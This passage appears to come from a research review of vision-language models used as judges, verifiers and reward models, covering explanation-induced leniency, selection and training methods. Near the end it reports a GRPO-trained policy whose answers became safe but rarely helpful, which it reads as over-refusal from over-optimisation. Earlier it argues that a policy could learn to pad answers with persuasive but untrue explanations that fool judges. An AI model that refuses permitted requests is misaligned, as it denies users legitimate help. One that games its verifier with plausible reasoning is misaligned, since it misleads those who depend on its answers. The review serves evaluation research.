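Qwen was already a lenient judge, and the chain of thought made it much more lenient, moving its criterion by −0.76. Its sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was already poor and stayed near 0.5. At that level, it would rate a random right answer above a random wrong one only about 64% of the time.

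Averaged over the 14 judges, the criterion moved by −0.39 with plain justifications, −0.45 with chains of thought and −0.39 with persuasion. Average sensitivity rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which could be chance. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity with plain justifications runs from −0.16 to +0.26. This is wide compared with the judges' average sensitivity of about 0.6, so explanations could still somewhat help or harm discrimination.

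An explanation makes a judge more lenient only if it supports the particular answer. Vacuous explanations made judges slightly stricter, by 0.08 on average, and mismatched ones made them much stricter, by 0.95.

### Which judges resisted

When explanations were present, the rate at which the eight open models rejected wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average. For four of the six proprietary models, it fell by between 4 and 13 points. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers.

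Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without explanations and 63.5% to 67.7% with them. Its criterion rose by about the same small amount for plain, persuasive and vacuous text, so the content made little difference. Luna rejected 28.1% of wrong answers without explanations and 34.4% to 39.3% with them. It also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but vacuous text produced a similar improvement, so the gain may not have come from what the explanations said.

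Luna was less resistant on a second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes. With plain explanations, the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 75.0% to 70.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 92.5% to 90.8%. The average for the 12 judges that Cai and colleagues tested on this set fell from 73.0% to 57.5%. Drawing a red box around the object named in the answer lowered it further, to 50.3%. The box should have made a wrong answer easier to catch, since it showed the judge which object the answer had confused with the right one.

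Poor visual perception can't explain all of these failures. Cai and colleagues also wrote deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions, 93% of which the judges themselves answered correctly. The judges rejected 84% of these wrong answers when no explanation was given and about 77% when a persuasive one was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every easy question correctly, but accepted 14% of the wrong answers without an explanation and about 20% with one.

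### Warnings in the prompt

Cai and colleagues tried adding a single sentence to the judging prompt. These are the average rejection rates for ten judges, in percent:

| Explanation and added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2 | 22.5 |
| Persuasive explanation, no added instruction | 24.4 | 11.3 |
| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4 | 14.3 |
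| Determine your own answer first | 27.5 | 13.3 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3 | 11.7 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2 | 11.2 |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2 | 11.8 |

Asking the judge to be conservative worked best, but it recovered only 6 of the 15.8 points lost and made the judge reject more right answers. Sensitivity, calculated from these averages, rose only from 0.52 to 0.55, so the instruction mostly moves the judge's threshold for accepting answers part of the way back. Warning the judge about the explanation had almost no effect.

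The effects of these instructions varied widely between models. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers from 25.8% to 48.5%, higher than its rate without explanations, but slightly lowered InternVL3.5-8B's. Summarising the explanation first roughly doubled Qwen3-VL-8B's rate and reduced Gemma 3-27B's by about 9 percentage points. Developers would have to test each instruction on the model they plan to use as the judge.

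Asking the judge to determine its own answer may deserve a fairer test, because the prompt allowed the judge to output only a letter. It couldn't write down its own answer and compare the candidate answer with it. In a separate test with six open models, Cai and colleagues let the judges reason in writing before the verdict. This made them more lenient towards wrong answers even when no explanation was given, and plausible explanations still raised their ratings.

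### When a verdict should change

JUPE shows that verdicts can change when the answer stays the same. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general test. A judge's verdict should stay the same when only the presentation of the evidence changes, and it should change when a change in the facts alters the outcome. The second requirement is needed because a judge that always returns "failure" would meet the first.

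The GridWM-Judge benchmark uses simple simulated grids in which an agent opens doors, handles objects and avoids hazards. The judge receives a sequence of frames, either combined in one image or as separate images, and decides whether the agent completed its task. For each successful run, the simulator also creates a failed one by making a small change to the world and replaying the same actions.

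| Model | Successful runs accepted: combined / separate (%) | Successes told apart from matched failures: combined / separate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28 / 78 | 22 / 72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72 / 67 | 67 / 67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67 / 67 | 0 / 0 |

GPT-4o accepted far more successful runs when the same evidence was presented as separate frames. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict in both formats every time, but only because it labeled nearly every run a failure. Qwen3-235B accepted two-thirds of the successful runs and never distinguished a success from its matched failure. The rounded figures fit a sample of about 18 runs, so only large differences mean much; GPT-4o's difference is about nine runs.

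These errors come from the layout of the images rather than from misleading text, and grid worlds differ greatly from photographs. The test would still be useful for verifiers that read answers. Rewording a description of a zebra should not change the verdict, but changing the zebra to a deer should reverse it. MJ1's training checks for position bias by swapping two answers, but order is only one of the many ways presentation can vary.

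### Verifiers that read a policy's reasoning

When a policy reasons before answering, the verifier usually receives the reasoning and the answer together. Cai and colleagues tested a similar setup in which Gemini 3 Flash generated both. Eight judges rejected an average of 42.2% of its wrong answers without seeing its reasoning and 29.5% when they could read it. In another test, with six open judges, explanations had a larger effect when they were in the same response as the answer than when the prompt presented them separately.

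The consequences depend on how developers use the verifier's output. If they keep every answer the verifier accepts, more wrong answers will get through when the answers include reasoning. A stricter cut-off, chosen on answers that include reasoning, can correct much of this because the verifier's sensitivity hasn't changed. If developers instead compare answers that all include equally plausible reasoning, the shift should largely cancel.

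A verifier's leniency toward answers with a chain of thought won't cancel out when it compares answers and only some include one. In the signal detection model, lowering the cut-off for accepting an answer by 0.76 has the same effect as raising every impression by 0.76. For Qwen3-VL-32B, that is more than the average gap between right and wrong answers, so a wrong answer with a chain of thought would beat a right answer without one slightly more often than not. JUPE didn't test such comparisons, but if they turn out this way, a policy trained on the verdicts would learn to add explanations whether or not they were true.

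Hiding the reasoning from the verifier, as FaithEyes does when it checks crops, prevents the verifier from relying on the text instead of the image. But the reasoning can also contain evidence of an error. In the triangle problem, the final answer is right, and only the written steps show the misread angle. A verifier could judge the answer alone first, then check the reasoning separately, claim by claim. More specific instructions may also help. When Cai and colleagues asked five judges to consider correctness, visual grounding and explanation quality together, plain explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 8.3 points instead of 12.8.

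Most of this evidence comes from general VLMs prompted to act as judges, including all the judges in JUPE, the informativeness study and GridWM-Judge. The proprietary models in JUPE also ran with little or no reasoning of their own. The exceptions are the findings on text-only shortcuts, which concern trained reward models, and those of Park and colleagues, who tested two trained judges. Nobody has reported JUPE results for VL-GenRM, R1-Reward or the other trained verifiers. Training on preference labels could make them more resistant to misleading text, especially if the wrong answers in their data are well argued. But many of them started from Qwen models, and Qwen3-VL-8B was among the most easily misled judges in JUPE. It rejected 40.6% of wrong answers when it saw no chain of thought, but only 12.5% when it read one.

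## Using verifiers to select, correct and train

A verifier's accuracy matters only if it leads to better answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this for VL-GenRM on LLaVA-Wild, a set of 60 open-ended questions about images. Three policies each generated 16 answers to every question, and a verifier picked one. The first column gives the policy's score without any selection:

| Policy | No selection | Bradley-Terry | Yes/no | VL-GenRM, first stage | VL-GenRM, finished |
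|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.2 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 78.2 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 78.0 | 73.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.5 |
| Average change | | −1.8 | −0.7 | +0.6 | +0.9 |

The finished VL-GenRM improved the policies by 0.9 points on average. Zhang and colleagues claim that it consistently beats the Bradley-Terry and yes/no verifiers, but in their own results for the Qwen policy, VL-GenRM added 0.8 points and the other two added 2.0 each. Extra rounds of training on its own critiques reduced VL-GenRM's gain on Qwen from 1.3 points to 0.8.

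VL-GenRM looks like the safer choice because it never made a policy worse, while the other two verifiers each lowered the scores of two policies. A random pick from 16 answers should be about as good as a single sampled answer, so the 4.7-point drop on LLaVA-Next suggests that the Bradley-Terry model scored worse answers higher, unless the baseline answers came from a more careful decoding method. With only 60 questions, many of these differences could be due to chance.

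### Do benchmark scores predict selection?

Developers usually choose a verifier by its benchmark score. The best evidence for doing so comes from the VL-RewardBench paper, as cited by Li and colleagues, who trained the linear heads. For generative judges, accuracy on VL-RewardBench had a correlation above 0.9 with best-of-N accuracy on MMMU-Pro.

The correlation is strong, but the choice of test probably raised it. Some of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs are answers to MMMU-Pro problems, and a judge that can solve such problems should do well on both. A high correlation across judges of very different ability also doesn't show that the benchmark can distinguish between two good ones. In the VL-GenRM results, the four verifiers rank on average in the same order as on VL-RewardBench, but on the Qwen policy the order is roughly reversed.

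*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests closer to selection. For the first, people ranked answers from eight models to 240 questions about images. A verifier has to pick the best of four answers, so random choice would get 25%. The second test does the same for 495 questions about videos.

| Verifier | VL-RewardBench | Best of four, images | Best of four, video |
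|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 87.1 | 50.1 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 70.0 | 55.0 | 48.7 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 69.0 | 52.9 | 46.7 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 44.0 | 56.3 | 40.2 |
| Molmo2-4B, untrained | 59.6 | 61.7 | 43.2 |
| Molmo2-4B, trained as a reward model | 82.2 | 62.5 | 50.7 |

Training Molmo2-4B as a reward model raised its VL-RewardBench score by 22.6 points but its image test score by only 0.8 points, or two questions. LLaVA-Critic scored 25 points below Skywork-VL Reward on VL-RewardBench but slightly above it on the image test. Training Molmo2-4B added 7.5 points on the video test, which is more consistent with its VL-RewardBench gain.

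These tests also differ slightly from best-of-N because the four answers come from different models, so a verifier can do well by recognising the style of the strongest one. GPT-5 was also one of the eight models, which may have helped it on the image test.

### Votes and verifiers

Li and colleagues tested selection directly in October 2026. They sampled 16 answers to each of 2,500 prompts from Qwen3-VL policies with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. The prompts asked for captions of photographs, solutions to MathVista and MMMU problems, and answers to 500 hard questions written by Claude. The benchmark accuracy of their linear heads didn't predict how much the heads improved selection.

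For captions, they used CHAIR, which here is the share of captions that mention at least one object from a fixed list that isn't in the photograph. The policies' most probable captions had rates between 34.6% and 40.2%. The captions chosen by the 8B head, trained on edited captions, were slightly worse in all four tests, at 37.6% to 41.4%. Always choosing the best of the 16 captions would have brought the rate below 10%, so the pools contained good captions that the head didn't select.

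The heads' results on edited captions help explain why they failed to pick the most accurate of 16 independently written captions. The heads nearly always scored a caption above a copy with one planted error, but the error lowered the score by only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores within a pool. Ordinary differences between captions could easily outweigh a drop of that size.

On MathVista and MMMU, taking the most common answer beat the head by 1.4 to 3.8 points. The hard questions gave a different result, shown here as the percentage of correct answers:

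| Method of choosing | 2B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer, no selection | 68.4 | 64.8 |
| Random choice | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| Most common answer | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Untrained 2B model's probability | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| 2B head | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| 8B head | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Perfect choice | 94.0 | 88.4 |

With the 8B policy, voting added only 2 points because the policy often repeated the same wrong answer. If a photograph shows four horses and 14 of 16 answers are "three", a vote picks the wrong number, but a verifier could still choose one of the two correct answers. The 2B head beat the vote by 10.8 points and the 8B head by 7.2.

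Training the heads may have contributed little to this. An untrained 2B model, used only to measure how probable each answer was, beat the vote by 9.2 points, and the 2B head's small lead over it could be due to chance. Most of the benefit seems to have come from using a different model. The 2B head also beat the 8B head by 3.6 points here, although the 8B head is slightly better on VL-RewardBench.

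The question set is unusual in that the 8B policy did worse on it than the 2B policy. The result still shows that how much a verifier helps depends on the mistakes the policy makes. A policy's samples can agree on a wrong answer, so a developer can't tell from the samples alone whether to trust the vote. Checking a few hundred answers from the actual policy would be more informative than comparing benchmark scores.

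### Training on the policy's own errors

A verifier that has to rank one policy's answers may be best trained on those answers. Li and colleagues took candidates from the same pools, used simple programs to mark each as a success or a failure, and paired one of each for the same prompt. They used CHAIR to mark captions and compared MathVista and MMMU answers with the known answers. They then trained a 2B linear head on the resulting 3,462 pairs.

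The captions chosen by the new head mentioned absent objects 5.1 points less often than the policies' most probable captions (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1 points). Although this head chose the most accurate captions, it was less accurate on VL-RewardBench than the head trained on caption edits (61.5% versus 67.9%), even on the benchmark's hallucination pairs (68.8% versus 76.9%).

A likely reason is that the two tasks compare different things. Benchmark pairs contrast answers from other models, often with errors much like the planted ones, while the new pairs contrast this policy's successes with its failures. About 70% of the new pairs also came from MathVista and MMMU, so the head learned from relatively few captions.

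The 5.1-point gain should be discounted somewhat. CHAIR was used both to label the training data and to measure the result, so the gain shows only that the chosen captions mentioned fewer objects from CHAIR's list that were absent from the photograph. The captions could still contain wrong colours or counts, or leave out more of what the photograph shows. The training pairs also came from the same pools used in the test. A version trained without any pairs from one of the two caption sets reduced hallucination on that set by 4.1 points, which is a fairer estimate.

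A lower benchmark score isn't inevitable, either. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that the new head scores lower on every reward benchmark, but their figures show a small gain on the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, from 53.3% to 53.9%. At 4B, a head trained first on caption edits and then on the policy's errors scored 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, one point more than with caption edits alone.

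The method also worked for generated images. An 8B head trained on 3,000 pairs labelled by an object detector chose from 12 images, and its choices satisfied the prompt 5.4 points more often than random ones. Here too, the same detector labelled the training pairs and measured the results. A 2B head trained on caption edits did 6.5 points worse than random choice.

### Correcting answers with critiques

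Selection can't help when every sampled answer is wrong. A critique might, because the policy can use it to write a better answer. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-V*, pair a policy, which they call the reasoner, with a separate critic:

1. The reasoner answers a question about an image.
2. The critic reads the question and answer, looks at the image and writes a critique.
3. The reasoner receives the critique as part of its next prompt and answers again.

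The exchange can continue until it reaches a limit or the critic approves the answer, though the tests used two rounds. The reasoner's weights never change. Zhang and colleagues compare the critique to the gradient in ordinary training, except that it is used to change the prompt.

To train the critic, they had GPT-4o insert between one and five false details into correct answers. Three other VLMs then wrote critiques of each altered answer. Because the inserted errors are known, a program can score a critique with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of real errors that the critique found by the number of distinct items in the two lists combined:

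J = |G ∩ C| / |G ∪ C|

The base score for a critique is |G ∩ C| / |G ∪ C|, where G is the set of inserted errors and C is the set of errors the critique reports. Suppose GPT-4o inserted three errors. A critique that reports three errors, two of them real, scores 2/4 = 0.5. A critique that finds all three but also reports seven false errors scores 3/10 = 0.3. The final score adds a weighted rating from GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues ranked the critiques by this score and used DPO to train Qwen2-VL-7B to prefer the better ones. Their dataset covers 29,012 questions.

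This rewards critiques for finding errors without nitpicking, which verdict-based filters don't do. But every answer in the DPO data contains an error, so the critic never learns to accept a correct answer. In use, many of the reasoner's first answers are already correct, and a false objection could lead it to abandon one.

The scores before and after correction were:

| Benchmark | Qwen2-VL-7B | DeepSeek-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
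|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 61.4 → 73.2 | 35.3 → 53.1 | 37.8 → 53.1 |
| MathVerse | 25.8 → 32.9 | 18.4 → 28.9 | 26.0 → 30.5 |
| RealWorldQA | 70.1 → 74.9 | 58.1 → 62.1 | 50.7 → 63.5 |
| MMBench | 80.7 → 82.8 | 73.5 → 79.0 | 68.4 → 73.8 |
| SEEDBench | 74.7 → 76.5 | 70.2 → 70.6 | 65.6 → 70.1 |
| MMT-Bench | 60.4 → 62.0 | 46.5 → 53.6 | 36.0 → 47.4 |
| ScienceQA | 73.4 → 74.5 | 61.7 → 67.1 | 60.8 → 65.2 |
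| MMStar | 60.7 → 56.2 | 37.1 → 41.4 | 32.2 → 38.4 |

Scores rose in 23 of 24 cases, most of all on MathVista. The exception was Qwen on MMStar, which lost 4.5 points. (A second table in the paper gives LLaVA's corrected MMT-Bench score as 49.7 instead of 47.4.)

The large gains for DeepSeek and LLaVA are less impressive than they look because the critic is built on Qwen2-VL-7B, a stronger model than either, and its critiques can include the answer. In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA gets the capital of Oregon wrong and the critique gives the correct answer, Salem. On seven of the eight benchmarks, both corrected models still scored below Qwen2-VL-7B alone, so using Qwen directly would usually have worked better.

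Qwen's own results are the better test, because the critic has no such head start. Zhang and colleagues ran two controls on three benchmarks:

| Qwen2-VL-7B with | MathVista | MMT-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 61.4 | 60.4 | 80.7 |
| The Critic-V prompt, but no critique | 61.8 | 59.0 | 81.0 |
| Critiques from an untrained critic | 63.4 | 57.8 | 82.1 |
| Critiques from the trained critic | 73.2 | 62.0 | 82.8 |

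Training the critic added almost 10 points on MathVista and turned a loss into a small gain on MMT-Bench. On MMBench, an untrained critic provided two-thirds of the improvement. Each critique adds a few dozen tokens, so the reasoner's second attempt probably accounts for much of the extra computation.

### Training a policy on a verifier's choices

Selection and correction both require running a verifier every time the policy answers. If the policy learns from the verifier during training, it can then answer without it.

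Li and colleagues tested this with one round of DPO on their 2B policy. They made pairs from the policy's own answers in three ways, and the resulting captions compare as follows:

| DPO pairs | Captions with an absent object (%) | Share of mentioned objects that are absent (%) | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 44.6 | 8.3 | 245 |
| One success and one failure | 41.4 | 7.3 | 242 |
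| 8B head's highest and lowest scores | 39.0 | 7.9 | 228 |
| Two answers in random order | 41.2 | 8.2 | 245 |

Pairs in random order reduced the first measure by 3.4 points, more than half of the largest reduction, so most of the effect doesn't seem to depend on knowing which answer is better. The head's pairs led to the lowest rate on that measure but also shortened captions by 7%, and shorter captions have fewer chances to mention something absent. The pairs of successes and failures did best on the per-object measure, although that set was also the largest. None of the three significantly changed accuracy on MathVista or MMMU. Li and colleagues conclude that the verifier's contribution to training the policy has not yet been shown.

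Wang and colleagues report a more positive result. They used Skywork-VL Reward to build preference data for Mixed Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO, and found that multimodal reasoning improved significantly. But as the random pairs show, without a control it is hard to tell how much a policy gained from the reward model and how much it gained from more training on its own answers.

Yang and colleagues designed their reward model with GRPO in mind, where the verifier scores new answers as the policy changes. The model takes all the candidate answers in one input, separated by markers, and a small head scores each one. With four answers, this is up to 3.9 times as fast as scoring them separately. Each answer's score can also depend on the answers before it, but not on those after it, so Yang and colleagues shuffle the order during training.

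GRPO with this reward model, which compares answers directly, reportedly improved open-ended answers substantially and preserved results on standard benchmarks. With a reward model that scored answers one at a time, training was unstable and often failed to converge. Direct comparison may suit GRPO because GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group. But in the tests with Molmo2-4B, the one-at-a-time model was also much less accurate, averaging 54.0% over six reward benchmarks against 64.8% for the comparison model. Its lower accuracy, rather than separate scoring, could have caused the instability.

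On Qwen3-VL-4B, separate scoring did better than the other design on VL-RewardBench (67.4% against 63.6%) but worse at finding the best of four answers about images (49.6% against 58.8%). Choosing the reward model by its VL-RewardBench score would therefore have meant choosing the one that was worse at selecting answers.

### Comparing DPO, PPO and GRPO

Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, trained Qwen3-VL policies of three sizes on the same 39,369 preference pairs, about a quarter of which concern safety. The methods included DPO, GRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older form of reinforcement learning. They also tested reinforcement learning with a generative reward model and their own method, PrefMind, which trains the policy and a critic together. The table gives the change in the average of eight scores, compared with the original policy:

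| Method | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +3.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| PPO | +2.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| GRPO | +4.3 | −0.4 | −1.7 |
| Generative reward model | −0.8 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| PrefMind | +2.4 | +2.4 | +3.5 |

GRPO worked best for the smallest policy but made the two larger ones worse. DPO also helped mainly at 2B. The best method for one policy size may therefore not be the best for another.

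The 4B policy's average fell by just 0.4 points after GRPO, but its results on SIUO, one of the safety benchmarks, changed much more. SIUO tests requests that become risky only when the text and image are combined, and measures whether an answer is safe, effective, or both. The share of safe answers rose from 43.7% to 70.7%, but the share of effective answers fell from 92.2% to 24.0%, and the share that were both fell from 40.7% to 9.6%. The average fell so little because a 17.5-point gain on another safety benchmark offset much of the loss.

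Zou and colleagues interpret this as a sign of over-optimisation, meaning that training kept optimising the policy for the safety reward after this had stopped improving its answers. The policy may have learned to refuse too often. The evidence is indirect, but this is the clearest measured case of over-optimisation among the policies covered here that were trained with learned rewards. It resembles the longer, more hallucinated answers in Sun and colleagues' early experiments. A direct test would track the reward model's score and an independent measure of quality throughout training, and look for the point where the score keeps rising while quality falls.

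The data alone can't explain the collapse, because PPO used the same pairs and left the 4B policy effective 88.0% of the time. The reinforcement learning method or its settings must have mattered. At 2B, however, both methods lowered the effective share from 49.7%, PPO to 23.4% and DPO to 26.3%.

### Training the policy and critic together

PrefMind starts with two copies of the same VLM. One becomes the policy, which Zou and colleagues call the generator, and the other becomes the critic. For each preference pair:

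1. The critic compares the two answers, explains its reasoning and chooses one.
2. The generator reads the critic's explanation, but not its choice, and makes its own judgement.
3. The critic reads the generator's explanation and judges the pair again.
4. If the generator's judgement and the critic's second judgement both match the human label, the generator writes an improved version of the preferred answer.
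5. The critic compares the new answer with the old one, without being told which is which. The generator earns a reward if the critic chooses the new answer.

Each judgement scores +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, with further adjustments for the discussion. Suppose the critic first picks the deer description, the generator picks the zebra description and its explanation mentions the stripes, and the critic then changes its choice. The generator's judgement and the critic's revision each get 1.5. If the critic instead starts with the zebra description and switches to the deer, its revision gets −2. The generator gets −1 even if its judgement was right, because its explanation may have caused the mistake. Pairs that don't reach step 4 go into a queue for another attempt.

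The comparison in step 5 trains only the generator, which keeps the critic from learning to approve whatever the generator writes.

PrefMind had the highest average score of the methods at 4B and 8B, and it largely avoided the collapse seen with GRPO. On SIUO, 89.2% of the 4B generator's answers were effective, and 43.7% were both safe and effective, up from 40.7%. At 2B, PrefMind's average was lower than DPO's and GRPO's. Zou and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be unable to turn a discussion of preferences into better answers.

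The discussion between the critic and the generator may not contribute to the improvement. During training of the 4B models, the critic was less accurate after reading the generator's feedback than before, so the feedback sometimes made it change a correct judgement. But using two separate models seems important. When a single model played both roles, its judgements were nearly as accurate, but its average score rose by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.4 for two models.

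Better judgement also didn't guarantee better answers. At 4B parameters, the policies trained with PPO and GRPO were more accurate judges than PrefMind's generator, but their answers improved less. When Zou and colleagues gave less weight to the reward for writing answers, PrefMind's generator became 1.5 points more accurate as a judge, but its answers improved less.

PrefMind's 4B generator gained 7.0 points on LLaVA-Wild, where GPT-4.1 graded the answers, as it did on the other benchmarks that needed a judge. If GPT-4.1 favours informative answers as strongly as GPT-4o did in the tests of informativeness bias, part of that gain could come from a change of style that people wouldn't prefer.
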